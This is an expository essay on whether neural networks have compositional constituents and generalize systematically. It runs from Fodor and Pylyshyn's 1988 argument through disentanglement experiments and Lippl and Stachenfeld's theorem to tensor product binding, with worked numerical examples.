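Fodor and Pylyshyn took systematic behaviour as given and inferred internal structure as its best explanation. Someone who inspects a trained network doesn't yet know whether its behaviour is systematic, and hopes to infer that from the structure. This requires finding constituents in the network, and it also requires that constituents lead to systematic behaviour.

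### A node labelled "A and B"

Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the difference with two machines that can infer A from "A and B". One is a small network with nodes labelled "A and B", "A" and "B", where a node is either a unit or a group of units that acts as one. The network makes the inference when its "A and B" node activates its "A" node. The other machine writes expressions on a tape and follows a rule to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears.

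| | Labelled network | Tape machine |
|---|---|---|
| What represents "A and B" | A node with no meaningful parts | An expression that contains "A" |
| Why A follows | A connection runs from this node to the "A" node | The rule covers every expression of the form "P and Q" |
| What it takes to infer C from "C and D" | More nodes and another connection | Nothing new |
| What happens if someone changes the labels or symbols | The network behaves as before | The machine behaves differently |

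A node that a researcher labels "A and B" has no part that means A, even though the label contains the letter A. The node's link to the "A" node is a separate fact about the wiring, so another network could have that link but lack the one to "B", or could infer A from "A and B and C" but not from "A and B". The same is true if the node is spread over many units. A pattern over 500 units has constituents only if some of its parts have meanings of their own.

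The same reasoning applies to the conjunction units that researchers find today. Suppose researchers label a unit in an image network "red and square". The unit's activity is a single number, so no part of it can mean "red". A unit for red and a unit for square may cause that activity, but they are not parts of it. If later layers read only the conjunction unit, the network must learn a connection from it to the answer "red", and a separate connection to that answer from a "red and circle" unit.

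Training can provide such connections for the combinations in the data. A held-out blue circle may have no unit. If one exists by chance, it will have been at zero throughout training, and in standard training the errors on an example don't change the outgoing weights of a unit that is at zero. A network that relies entirely on conjunction units should therefore fail on the blue circle. A network whose later layers also take input from separate units for colour and shape may succeed, and its conjunction units may not matter. The label "red and square" fits the red-square unit equally well in both networks.

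Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered a proposal to represent "John loves Mary" as a set of features: "John-subject", "loves" and "Mary-object". Each hyphenated feature combines a person with a position, and "John-subject" has no more in common with "John-object" than with any other feature. Such sets also cannot distinguish some longer sentences. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has exactly the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features could separate the two, but the network would need about as many features as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

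They also warned against mistaking a definition for a list of constituents. If a network represents "cup" with a set of features that includes "has a handle", that feature helps define a cup, but it is not a part of "cup" in the way that "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary". On this view, splitting an autoencoder's "Einstein" unit into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E" analyzes one concept and does not show that the network can combine concepts into new structures.

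### Composition without concatenation

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that the 1988 argument proves too much. It starts from networks in which each concept has its own node and extends the conclusion to all networks. But everyone in the debate, including Fodor and Pylyshyn, agrees that a network can implement a Turing machine, which has constituents. Chalmers compares Fodor and Pylyshyn to a scientist who proves that life cannot arise on any planet, then exempts Earth because we already know it is inhabited.

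Chalmers thinks the mistake is to assume that each concept has a fixed place. If "John" is always the same node, John as lover and John as beloved look identical. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern over many units, and the pattern for John can change with his position in the sentence. Some readers take the original argument to be about any system without classical constituents, whether or not it is a network. On that reading, the argument exempts networks that have classical constituents. Chalmers answers that it then simply assumes that only classical constituents can support composition.

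The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a code of this kind, called a tensor product representation. It represents a sentence as a sum of patterns, one for each word in its position, so every constituent can affect every unit. Smolensky also let constituents vary with context, so that "coffee" in "can with coffee" need only resemble "coffee" in "man with coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that resemblance is not enough for inference. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This conclusion follows only if "slower than" stands for the same relation throughout, and nobody had explained what kind of resemblance would work instead.

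Van Gelder's *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* distinguishes two styles of composition. In *concatenative* composition, the classical style, the representation of the whole contains the representations of its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. *Functional* composition, which is typical of connectionist models, requires only a general and reliable way to get from the parts to the whole and back.

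Arithmetic provides a simple example of functional composition. Let red be 1 and blue be 2, let square be 1 and circle be 2, and represent each object by the number

2^colour × 3^shape.

Suppose a code multiplies a number for colour (2 for red, 4 for blue) by a number for shape (3 for square, 9 for circle). A red square is 2 × 3 = 6, and a blue circle is 4 × 9 = 36. Neither digit of 36 means "blue", but anyone can recover the colour by counting how many times 2 divides the number. The rule also covers pairs nobody has encoded before, so the code is compositional even though the parts don't appear in the whole.

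A network that had to decompress a code like this into words, rearrange them and compress them again would just be implementing a classical system. Chalmers therefore tested whether a network could transform the code directly. He used five names and five verbs, which gave 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John". One network learned to compress each sentence into the activations of 13 units and to decompress it again. A second network learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into the 13 numbers for its passive. After it had trained on 75 pairs, Chalmers tested it on the other 50 active sentences, and all 50 outputs decompressed into the correct passive. The reverse transformation worked equally well.

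This experiment is a good counterexample to the claim that a process must extract the constituents before it can respond to structure. It is an easy test of systematic generalization, though. With 75 random training sentences, each name filled each position about 15 times, so the test reaches only Hadley's weak level. The compression network had also trained on all 250 sentences, including the test sentences, so only the second network was tested on held-out combinations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the code extends to new sentences. Chalmers did not offer it as a model of learning, and he notes that people do not need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

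### Can a part that is not there be a cause?

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky in 1990. When the tape machine writes "A and B", it also writes "A", so the rule has an actual "A" on the tape to respond to. In Smolensky's sum, only the activations of the units are actually present. The constituents are patterns that add up to those activations, but other patterns would add up to them too, just as 10 is both 7 + 3 and 6 + 4, so there is no clear reason to treat one split as the real one. If the constituents are not really there, they cannot cause anything, so they cannot explain the network's behaviour.

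Chalmers's network is some evidence against this claim, but the claim is about causes, so causal interventions test it more directly. If a constituent exists only in the researcher's description, we have no reason to expect that editing it will change the network's behaviour as the description predicts.

Several such edits have worked. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment with the word "short", the "starts with S" direction had a causal effect as a component of another unit, even though the unit labelled "starts with S" was inactive.

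McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, edited networks' representations of whole sentences in a similar way. In one example, they move "clever" from the subject to the object in a network's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". The network then behaves as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In GPT-OSS, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, edits of this kind produced the predicted behaviour 90.3% of the time on average. Griffiths and colleagues describe related work on operations, in which researchers extracted a pattern of activations from a few examples of words paired with their opposites and added it to the model's activations in a new context. The model then produced opposites there too, without being instructed to.

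We call the "A" on the tape a cause because changing it changes the output in a predictable way, whatever else is on the tape. Successful edits give us the same reason to call a component of the activations a cause. A defender of Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the cause is always the entire pattern of activations, and that an edit just replaces one entire pattern with another. This is true, but it is also true of the tape machine, whose whole physical state causes its next state, and we still call the "A" a cause. Relying on successful edits also answers the question about 7 and 3, since most ways of splitting up the activations would not yield edits that work.

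A mechanism that does causal work in some sentences may not do so in others. Griffiths and colleagues discuss a well-known mechanism that helps a language model complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The mechanism fails after small changes to the syntax, although its components also appear in other tasks.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky's architecture allows unsystematic networks as well as systematic ones, so it doesn't explain why minds *must* be systematic. Interventions can't answer this objection. Chalmers points out that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. In his view, a complete connectionist theory needs to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why normal development produces it. Connectionists had done the first but not the second. For artificial networks, the corresponding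 question is whether training produces the property. The failures on SCAN's "jump" test show that it often doesn't, even when the training data come from a perfectly systematic language.

### Constituents without systematic behaviour

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected that classical constituents don't guarantee systematicity either, because the processes that use them may be unsystematic. For example, a tape machine's grammar could allow only "John" before "loves" and only "Mary" after it. Its expression "John loves Mary" would have classical constituents, and its rules might respond to them, but it couldn't produce "Mary loves John". Similarly, a machine could infer P from "P and Q" except when P is the letter C.

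Fodor and Pylyshyn can rule out the second machine, since they require processes that apply to every expression of a given form. But to rule out the first, they must also assume that the grammar lets the same words fill both positions. This assumption is much like a connectionist's decision to build only networks that have a node for each thought.

Finding constituents in a network is therefore not enough to predict systematic generalization. Vegner and colleagues make the same point about systems with several modules, where systematic representations in one module will not produce systematic behaviour if an unsystematic module comes between them and the output.

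Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, looked for unsystematic processing in the meta-learning network with which Lake and Baroni had answered the 1988 challenge. They gave it commands with the same structure but different colour words. For one pattern, the network usually grouped the words in the same unintended way, but some choices of colour words changed its response. A process that depended only on structure would have treated them alike. In the artificial language where the network did worst, it confused the words for "twice" and "thrice" and got 41% of its answers right.

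Woydt and colleagues also found that 179 of 200 validation languages used combinations of rules that had occurred in training under other names, so the network may have memorized some of the combinations it seemed to compose. Their results are evidence against a process sensitive to structure, but because they did not look inside the network, it may still have constituents that it uses badly.

McCoy and colleagues suggest a different way compositional representations could fail to produce systematic generalization. A network might develop them only for the combinations it has encountered. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early system that stores a vector for each word in a table. Researchers reported that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes close to the vector for "queen". Later work has questioned such results, but even if they hold, nothing would have put the vector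 for "queen" in the right place if the word had been missing from the training data. The other vectors could still show a perfect compositional pattern, and someone who studied only those would wrongly expect the pattern to extend to "queen". McCoy and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether something similar happens in more complex networks.

### Three views of symbols in networks

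These arguments have left researchers with three main views of how neural networks relate to symbols. *Eliminativists* think that we can explain intelligent behaviour without symbols, a view that McCoy and colleagues trace to 1986 work by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland. Griffiths and colleagues (2025) partly agree. They argue that systematic behaviour is no longer good evidence for symbols in the human mind, because neural networks without built-in symbols now behave similarly. But they still use symbolic systems to describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, and they note that these networks learned from data that symbolic systems produced, such as language and computer code. They expect that what happens inside networks is somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them.

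*Implementationalists* hold that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Fodor and Pylyshyn took this position, as has the psychologist Gary Marcus since the 1990s. In 2025, Woydt and colleagues defended Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 requirements but thought no network had yet met them. In 2026, Goodale and Mascarenhas reached a similar conclusion about Lake and Baroni's network.

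*Limitivists* think that networks approximate symbol systems but never match them exactly. Smolensky took this view in 1988 and co-wrote the 2026 paper by McCoy and colleagues that defends it. They argue that edits that work 90.3% of the time show that GPT-OSS relies on something like symbols but does not treat them exactly as a symbol system would. The other edits could also have failed because the researchers located the symbols imprecisely. Another of their results is harder to explain that way. A decoder they trained to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's activations at the final full stop was 71% accurate. Its accuracy rose to 96% when they replaced those activations with idealized ones computed from an exactly symbolic formula. The decoder had apparently learned to rely on a structure that the real activations contain only approximately.

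Raphaël Millière takes a related position in an undated talk abstract from the Australian National University. He argues that modern networks do compute with constituents, but combine them through a "fuzzy" process that doesn't implement a classical system.

The views suggest different patterns of error on held-out combinations. If a network implements a symbol system, its errors should depend on factors such as length and memory, not on which words fill the positions. If it only approximates one, it should mostly succeed but make more errors where the training data favour a different answer. If it has nothing like symbols, its success should depend on how similar the new combination is to those in training. The image models tested by Camposampiero and colleagues come closest to this last pattern, since their accuracy mostly rose with the overlap between test and training pictures. Those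 models were much smaller than GPT-OSS and did a different task, so this result doesn't conflict with the GPT-OSS finding.

### What would show that a network has constituents

The debate yields a list of things to check. The list doesn't require concatenation, since the successful edits show that a part can have causal effects without having its own separate location. The last two rows come from Aizawa's objection and the word2vec example.

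| What to establish | Evidence that would show it | Does a logical label provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The representation of the whole has a part that means A. | A fixed procedure recovers A from the representation. | No. The label has a part that means A, but the unit may not. |
| The same part occurs in other combinations. | A probe trained on some combinations also finds A in others. | No. The label describes one unit's activity. |
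| The part contributes the same thing each time. | Exchanging A for C changes the content in the same way in every combination. | No. |
| The part affects behaviour. | Editing only that part changes the output as predicted. | No. Switching off the unit tests the whole conjunction. |
| Later processing is general. | The network treats all items in the same position alike. | No. The label does not describe later layers. |
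| All of this extends to held-out combinations. | The same procedure and the same edits work on combinations absent from training. | No. The label comes from combinations in the researcher's data. |

A logical label on its own therefore meets none of the requirements, but further experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. Mu and Andreas's test with blue water, for example, is evidence that the "water and not blue" unit as a whole affects behaviour, but not that the unit has a part for water or a part for blue. Zhang and colleagues' pairs of units are some evidence that the same part occurs in other combinations, but not that the part affects behaviour.

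## Separated factors and held-out combinations

A network would come close to having constituents if it encoded each underlying property of the input, such as colour or shape, independently of the others. Such a code has *separated factors*, which the literature calls "disentangled". The simplest such code for the coloured shapes uses two numbers. One is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the other is 1 for square and −1 for circle. The held-out blue circle is then (−1, −1), a pair that never occurred in training, although each of its values did.

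Many researchers expected networks with such codes to generalize systematically. If a later layer computes the colour from the first number alone, the shape can't affect its answer, so it should do as well on a blue circle as on a blue square. This reasoning assumes that the layers that produce the code will assign (−1, −1) to a kind of picture absent from training, and that the layers that use the code will still treat the two numbers independently. Researchers have since found networks that violate each assumption.

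### Measuring separation

Most of the experiments use variational autoencoders, or VAEs. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from the list. The β-VAE, a version designed to separate factors, minimizes

(error in rebuilding the picture) + β × (how far the code departs from independent random numbers).

A β-VAE with β = 1 is an ordinary VAE. Raising β pushes the network harder to separate factors but usually makes its reconstructed images less accurate.

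To measure how well the code separates properties, researchers need pictures whose true properties they know. In one common method, they fit a regression to predict each property from the code and check which of the code's numbers the regression relies on. The score is 1 if each number helps predict only one property, and it falls as numbers help predict several.

An accurate probe is much weaker evidence than a high score of this kind. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can read almost any smooth property from a network with enough units, even a random one. In their simulation with two underlying properties, probes recovered both almost perfectly from networks of 1,024 units, whether trained or untrained. The researchers then reversed the probe, predicting the activations from the two properties.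 The properties accounted for 99% of the variation in activations in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 78% in one trained without it, and about 20% in an untrained one.

They did the same with DINOv3-B/16, a pretrained vision model, using cartoon scenes of people and animals. Probes explained 88% of the variation in the figures' positions, but those positions explained only 18% of the variation in the activations. A successful probe can therefore leave most of a representation unexplained. The low percentage doesn't prove that the model mixes the positions together, because some of the remaining variation must encode other things in the scenes, such as which way people face.

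### Tests with whole ranges missing

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, compared VAEs with widely varying separation scores on two sets of artificial pictures. One set, dSprites, contains black-and-white images of a single shape that varies in five properties: type (square, ellipse or heart), size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. For an easy test, the researchers divided each property into three ranges, which gave 243 combinations, and left one out of training, a certain kind of ellipse in one corner. For a hard test, they left out every square in the right half of the picture. The training images still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

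Every model could rebuild the missing ellipses and none could rebuild the missing squares, whatever its separation score. The score did affect the kind of error. Models with mixed codes tended to put a blob in the right place, while those with better separated codes replaced the square with a different shape that had appeared at that position in training.

No VAE separated the factors perfectly, so Montero and colleagues also gave the true values of the properties directly to a decoder. The decoder also failed the hard test. They then tried a task that explicitly requires recombining properties, in which the network must change one property of a picture to match that of another. The network again passed the easy test. On the hard test, its error was 50 on training pictures and 346 on held-out ones.

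A network can pass the easy test without separated factors, because an ellipse left out of training closely resembles the ellipses just outside the missing range. Montero and colleagues suspect that earlier reports of success relied on tests like this. In one of those reports, a network with separated factors drew a room in a new combination of colours, but it wasn't clear how many similar rooms had been in its training set.

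A year later, in *Lost in Latent Space*, the same group (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) looked for the source of the error. They took models with very high separation scores and compared their codes for held-out pictures with the codes expected from the pictures' properties. The encoders had misplaced the held-out pictures, usually shifting them towards combinations from training. This happened even when the researchers trained the encoder to output the true properties directly. A code can therefore be almost perfectly separated on the training combinations but not on the held-out ones, and a score computed only on the training combinations won't reveal the problem.

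The same models succeeded when the missing combination was of a floor colour and a wall colour. According to Montero and colleagues, this is because floor colour and wall colour determine different pixels, so a network can learn a separate mapping for each. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the network must learn how they interact.

They also reproduced an earlier success in which the only object was a circle and the held-out positions were in the centre. Their network, which had a decoder designed to handle spatial position, gave the held-out circles the right codes. The same design failed when there were two shapes and one of them never appeared in the centre during training.

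Drawing may be an unfairly difficult test, since a network could recognize a blue circle without being able to draw one. In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) tested recognition instead. They trained autoencoders on a tenth of all combinations, froze them, and used a few labelled examples to fit simple models that predict each property from the code. Separation scores did not correlate with accuracy on new combinations, and raising β lowered accuracy. The layers just before or after the code often gave better results than the code. Autoencoders that passed a sequence of discrete symbols between encoder and decoder, in imitation of language, generalized better than those designed to separate factors.

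These results show that a more separated code does not reliably handle new combinations better. However, they come from small networks and artificial pictures, and some studies with other measures or tasks find that separation correlates with generalization.

### The decoder that drew several bumps

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) removed the encoder in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*. Their network receives two coordinates, *x* and *y*, which are fully separated by construction, and must draw a 28-by-28 picture with one Gaussian bump (a soft bright spot) at that position. In one version, two units carry the coordinates. In another, each coordinate has its own row of 28 units, and the activity in the row peaks at the coordinate's value.

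The training positions form a square ring around a large empty centre. Every value of *x* and every value of *y* occurs in training, but no pair from the centre does. A network that used the coordinates independently would still put the bump in the correct column and row for positions in the centre.

The trained networks did well on the ring, but for positions well inside the centre they drew several bumps, with the extra ones at training positions that shared the requested *x* or *y*. Liang and colleagues closely reproduced these pictures by adding the network's output for the requested *x* with an average *y* to its output for the requested *y* with an average *x*. The network had stored something like a set of training pictures for each coordinate, and it superimposed them.

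To see what became of the separated input, the researchers measured each layer in two ways. They fitted linear probes for *x* and *y*, and they calculated

separation = 1 − |*g*ₓᵧ| / (|*g*ₓₓ| + |*g*ᵧᵧ|).

Here *g*ₓₓ measures how strongly the layer's activations change when only *x* changes, *g*ᵧᵧ does the same for *y*, and *g*ₓᵧ measures how much the two changes point in the same direction. The score is 1 when the two changes are at right angles and 0.5 when they are identical. Both measures fell gradually from layer to layer, so the network mixed the factors it had received separately.

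The task doesn't require this mixing. Moving a round bump sideways and moving it upwards change the pixels in independent ways, so a correct picture would score 1 as long as the bump is well inside the frame. Liang and colleagues conclude that the mixing causes the failure, but one of their side experiments suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. They trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at every angle except those between 160° and 200°. In the gap, it drew a blend of the pictures at the two edges. There was only one factor, so there was nothing to mix, and the network's internal representations stayed smooth. Such networks seem to superimpose familiar outputs more generally.

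One of two changes that repaired the bump network was to its architecture. Each value of *x* and each value of *y* got its own 28-by-28 grid of weights, the same shape as the picture, and training penalized complicated grids. The grids turned into vertical and horizontal stripes, and the network could draw single bumps in the held-out region. Without the penalties, the new architecture had the lowest error on training positions but the highest on held-out ones.

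The other repair changed the training data instead of the architecture. Liang and colleagues added pictures of full vertical and horizontal stripes, each of which shows one coordinate on its own. A network trained only on stripes drew a plus sign at held-out positions. After they added a few bumps, all from outside the held-out region, it drew bumps there too. For pictures of width *N*, the number of training pictures needed for 90% accuracy grew in proportion to *N*³ with bumps alone, but only in proportion to *N* with stripes and bumps together.

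The input code separated *x* and *y* equally well in the networks that failed and the ones that succeeded, so one could not predict from the input code which networks would succeed. In the successful networks, later layers also contained separate traces of *x* and *y*, as stripes laid out like the picture.

### A theorem about sums

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, explain mathematically why a separated code can fail. They consider a network whose representation is fixed, so that training changes only the weights of a final sum. The output of such a network for any item is

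output = *a*₁ × (similarity to training item 1) + *a*₂ × (similarity to training item 2) + …,

where training sets the numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. The similarity of two items is the dot product of their activations, which means multiplying the activations unit by unit and adding up the results.

They assume that similarity depends only on how many properties two items share. A code with one unit for each colour and one for each shape satisfies this assumption. The layers of a very wide network with random weights also satisfy it when the network takes such a code as input, and these layers contain conjunctions of colour and shape as well.

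Under this assumption, the output is always a sum of values, one for each property of the item and one for each conjunction of its properties that occurred in training. For the coloured shapes,

output for a training item = *f*(colour) + *f*(shape) + *f*(colour and shape),

output for a held-out item = *f*(colour) + *f*(shape),

apart from a constant. To see why, divide the similarity of two items into an amount for sharing a colour, an amount for sharing a shape, and an extra amount for sharing both. Only a training item with the same colour and the same shape can contribute the extra amount, and a held-out combination has no such training item.

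The network can memorize any training set because the third term can take whatever value is needed, but on held-out pairs it can only add the other two terms. That is enough for AND and OR, which need only a sum followed by a threshold. It is also enough to learn an order, because you can find which of two items comes first by subtracting their ranks, and a difference is a kind of sum.

A model whose output for a held-out pair is the sum of one value per item can't learn "same or different". Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another, and the correct output is 1 for two items from the same group and −1 otherwise. If (A, C), (D, F), (A, F) and (D, C) are all held out, the model's outputs for the first two pairs must have the same total as its outputs for the last two, because both totals add the same four values. But the correct totals are 2 and −2.

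The theorem also helps explain the drawing experiments if we apply it to one pixel at a time. When floor colour and wall colour determine different pixels, each pixel depends on one property, so a sum is enough. In an image of a bump, a pixel is bright only when its column matches *x* and its row matches *y*, so its brightness is the product of a function of *x* and a function of *y*. Adding the two functions instead gives a plus sign or a scatter of bumps. The networks in those experiments changed their representations during training, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but their errors look like what a sum would produce.

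### The blue circle, worked out

Even when the right answer is a sum of feature values, the network may not learn the right sum. Suppose the targets are 2 for a red square, 0 for a red circle and 0 for a blue square. If red and square are worth 1 each and blue and circle −1 each, the sums match all three targets, and the held-out blue circle should be −2.

Suppose the code has a unit for each colour and each shape, with the value 1 when that property is present. It also has a conjunction unit for each colour and shape pair, with the value √*c* when both properties are present. An item's similarity to itself is then 2 + *c*. Two items that share one property have a similarity of 1, and two that share none have a similarity of 0.

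Training by gradient descent from zero finds the weights that fit the training items with the smallest sum of squares. In terms of similarities, let *a*₁ be the number for the red square and *a*₂ the number for each of the other two training items, which play symmetrical parts. Fitting the targets requires

(2 + *c*)*a*₁ + 2*a*₂ = 2,

*a*₁ + (2 + *c*)*a*₂ = 0.

The blue circle shares "circle" with the red circle, "blue" with the blue square, and nothing with the red square. Its output is therefore 2*a*₂, and solving the equations gives

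output for the blue circle = −4 / ((2 + *c*)² − 2).

| *c* | Value of red and of square | Value of blue and of circle | Extra value of the pair "red and square" | Output for the blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 0.57 | −0.29 | 0.86 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −0.14 | 1.14 | −0.29 |

All three networks fit the training items exactly. When *c* is 1 or 2, the units for "red and circle" and "blue and square" each contribute −0.29, which brings the output for those two items to 0. The separated code gives the right answer for the blue circle when there are no conjunction units, as researchers had expected. When the conjunction units are as strong as the others, the output is less than a third of the correct value.

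In that case, the network could still represent the correct solution by giving red and square the value 1, blue and circle the value −1, and the conjunctions 0, but the squares of those weights add up to 4. Using the conjunction units as well lowers the sum to 1.71, so training finds that solution instead. The conjunction units then learn part of what the colour and shape units should have learned, and they don't help with the blue circle because its own conjunction unit was never active during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*.

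The usual measurements would miss it. A linear probe can read colour perfectly at every value of *c* because the colour units are always present. Even the reversed probe of Kutluozen and colleagues barely detects it, because a code can be mostly separated and still perform poorly on the one held-out item. If all four items are equally common, colour and shape together predict (1 + *c*/2) / (1 + 3*c*/4) of the variation in the activations, which is 86% when *c* = 1.

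More varied training data reduces the leak. Lippl and Stachenfeld derive this for addition tasks in which the values of each property average zero. The training set contains every pair in which at least one value comes from a chosen set of *p* values, which also average zero. The network's outputs on the other pairs are then the correct sums multiplied by

*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*).

*S* is the share of the code that belongs to each single property, or 1/(2 + *c*) in the notation used above. If *S* = 0.4, the outputs are 67% of the correct size when *p* = 1 and 89% when *p* = 4. The result is the same whether the test values lie between the training values or beyond them.

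### Shortcuts

A leak of this kind makes an output too small but doesn't change its sign, so a network that only has to choose between two labels may still choose correctly. A more dangerous problem is *shortcut bias*, in which the network relies on a property that happened to predict the answer in training but doesn't determine it.

If the target for the same three training pictures is instead 1 for red and −1 for blue, shape is irrelevant. Shape still predicts the answer for two of the three pictures, since the only circle is red and one of the two squares is blue. Without conjunction units, the network ignores shape and gives −1 for the blue circle. With *c* = 1, it gives "circle" a value of 0.19 toward red, and the output for the blue circle weakens from −1 to −0.29.

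Lippl and Stachenfeld's formulas for two such cases imply, oddly, that an extra training picture can make the network's output worse. When *c* = 1, a network trained only on the red square and the blue square outputs −0.5 for the blue circle. Adding the red circle to the training set changes this to −0.29, which is further from the right answer. The red circle provides the first evidence about circles, but it also links circles with red.

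### Tasks that need conjunction units

Many tasks are impossible without conjunction units. Suppose each picture comes with a cue. If the cue is "colour", the answer is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and if the cue is "shape", it is 1 for square and −1 for circle. Changing red to blue must then lower the output by 2 under the colour cue and leave it unchanged under the shape cue. A network that only adds separate values for cue, colour and shape can't learn even the training set, because changing red to blue always has the same effect on the sum.

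A network can solve the problem with units that each represent a cue paired with a feature. It can assign 1 to "colour cue and red", −1 to "colour cue and blue", 1 to "shape cue and square", −1 to "shape cue and circle", and 0 to everything else. It then gives the right answers for a blue square even if blue squares never appeared in training, as long as blue appeared with the colour cue and square with the shape cue, because it doesn't need a unit for "blue and square".

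The relevant pairs have to occur in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a variant with two different cues that both mean "colour". If blue has appeared with only one of them, a person might realize that the other works the same way, but a network with a fixed code of this kind can't transfer what it has learned to the second cue.

Even when the pairs have occurred, a shortcut can interfere with generalization. If training leaves out every blue square, the colour cue goes with the answer 1 in two thirds of the remaining cases, and the shape cue goes with −1 in two thirds. A network can therefore get most of the training set right from one cue alone and memorize the exceptions with units for all three properties together. It will then get every blue square wrong, because the cue predicts the wrong answer in exactly those cases.

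Lippl and Stachenfeld simulated a larger version, with two features of six values each. Every simulated network scored either 100% or 0% on the held-out combinations. When the whole block of combinations was missing, a network succeeded only if its units for pairs were strong compared with its units for single properties. When fewer combinations were missing, the cue predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, and networks with a much wider range of codes succeeded.

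In the addition task, stronger conjunction units made the held-out answers worse, but in the cue task, units for the right pairs made correct answers possible. Someone who finds a unit for "red and square" in a network can't tell whether it will help or harm without knowing how the answer depends on the two properties, which combinations were in the training data, and how strong the unit is compared with the others. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this dependence on details could explain why studies of separated factors have disagreed so much.

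### Networks that learn their own features

The theorem applies only to fixed features, whereas ordinary training changes every layer. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore trained several standard image networks on pairs of handwritten digits or small photographs. They assigned a hidden value to each kind of image and trained the networks to output the sum of the two values. An additive model with a value for each component predicted the networks' outputs on held-out pairs very well. The outputs were too small by a roughly constant factor, as the theory predicts. Larger training sets brought them closer to the right size, as did moving the two images further apart, which weakened the conjunctions in the networks' internal representations.

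On the cue task, the same kinds of network did better than chance when few combinations were missing from training, but worse than chance when the whole block was missing. The worse-than-chance result suggests that they used the shortcut.

These results match the theory in direction but not in size. The convolutional networks' representations changed substantially during training, and the formula didn't predict the right values for them. The theory also fit less well for codes that networks had learned themselves. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined 1,800 VAEs trained to separate factors on dSprites, and found that the number of shared properties accounted for only part of the similarity between pictures. Averaged over many tasks, a readout from these codes still behaved much like a sum, but the strength of the conjunctions did not predict the size of the readout's errors.

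A network can also overcome the theorem's main restriction by changing its features during training. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained a network with one hidden layer on the "same or different" task, using perfectly separated inputs. When the initial weights were large, the network's features hardly changed and it failed on held-out pairs, as the theorem requires. When they were tiny, it learned new features and got the held-out pairs right.

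Each hidden unit in the successful network had identical weights for all the items in a group, so a unit that became active for A with B was also active for A with C, a combination that never occurred in training. This conjunction unit generalizes because it combines group membership, a factor that the input code did not contain. However, learning new features did not prevent the shortcut, since networks with tiny initial weights still failed the cue task when the whole block of combinations was missing.

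## Binding: which item fills which role

A code with separated factors works for a picture of one object, which has only one colour and one shape. But a picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same colours and shapes as a picture of a red circle and a blue square, so a list of active features doesn't show which colour goes with which shape. Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*.

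Word order creates the same problem in language. If a network has one vector for each word and represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same representation, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. A later layer that receives only this sum can't recover who is chasing whom.

Separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" would distinguish the two sentences, but these are the hyphenated features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. A network that has never encountered "hedgehog" as an object would have no feature for that combination. The alternative is to represent a word in a position by combining one vector for the word with another for the position.

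### Tensor products with small numbers

Smolensky's tensor product representation does this. It describes a structure as a set of *roles*, which are positions such as subject and object, and *fillers*, which are the items that occupy them. Every role and every filler has its own vector. In this example we can leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, and use vectors of two numbers:

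cats = (1, 2), dogs = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0), object = (1, 1).

The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies each number in the filler by each number in the role. The results form a grid with one row for each filler number and one column for each role number. The code for a sentence is the sum of its grids. In the table, a slash separates the two rows of a grid.

| | Cats chase dogs | Dogs chase cats |
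|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of the words | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Subject's grid | cats ⊗ subject = 1, 0 / 2, 0 | dogs ⊗ subject = 3, 0 / 1, 0 |
| Object's grid | dogs ⊗ object = 3, 3 / 1, 1 | cats ⊗ object = 1, 1 / 2, 2 |
| Sum of the grids | 4, 3 / 3, 1 | 4, 1 / 3, 2 |

The plain sums are the same, but the tensor codes differ. To recover the subject from a tensor code, we use the vector (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Its dot products with the rows of the first code are 4 − 3 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (1, 2), the vector for "cats". For the second code, they are 4 − 1 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, which gives (3, 1), the vector for "dogs". This operation is called *unbinding*.

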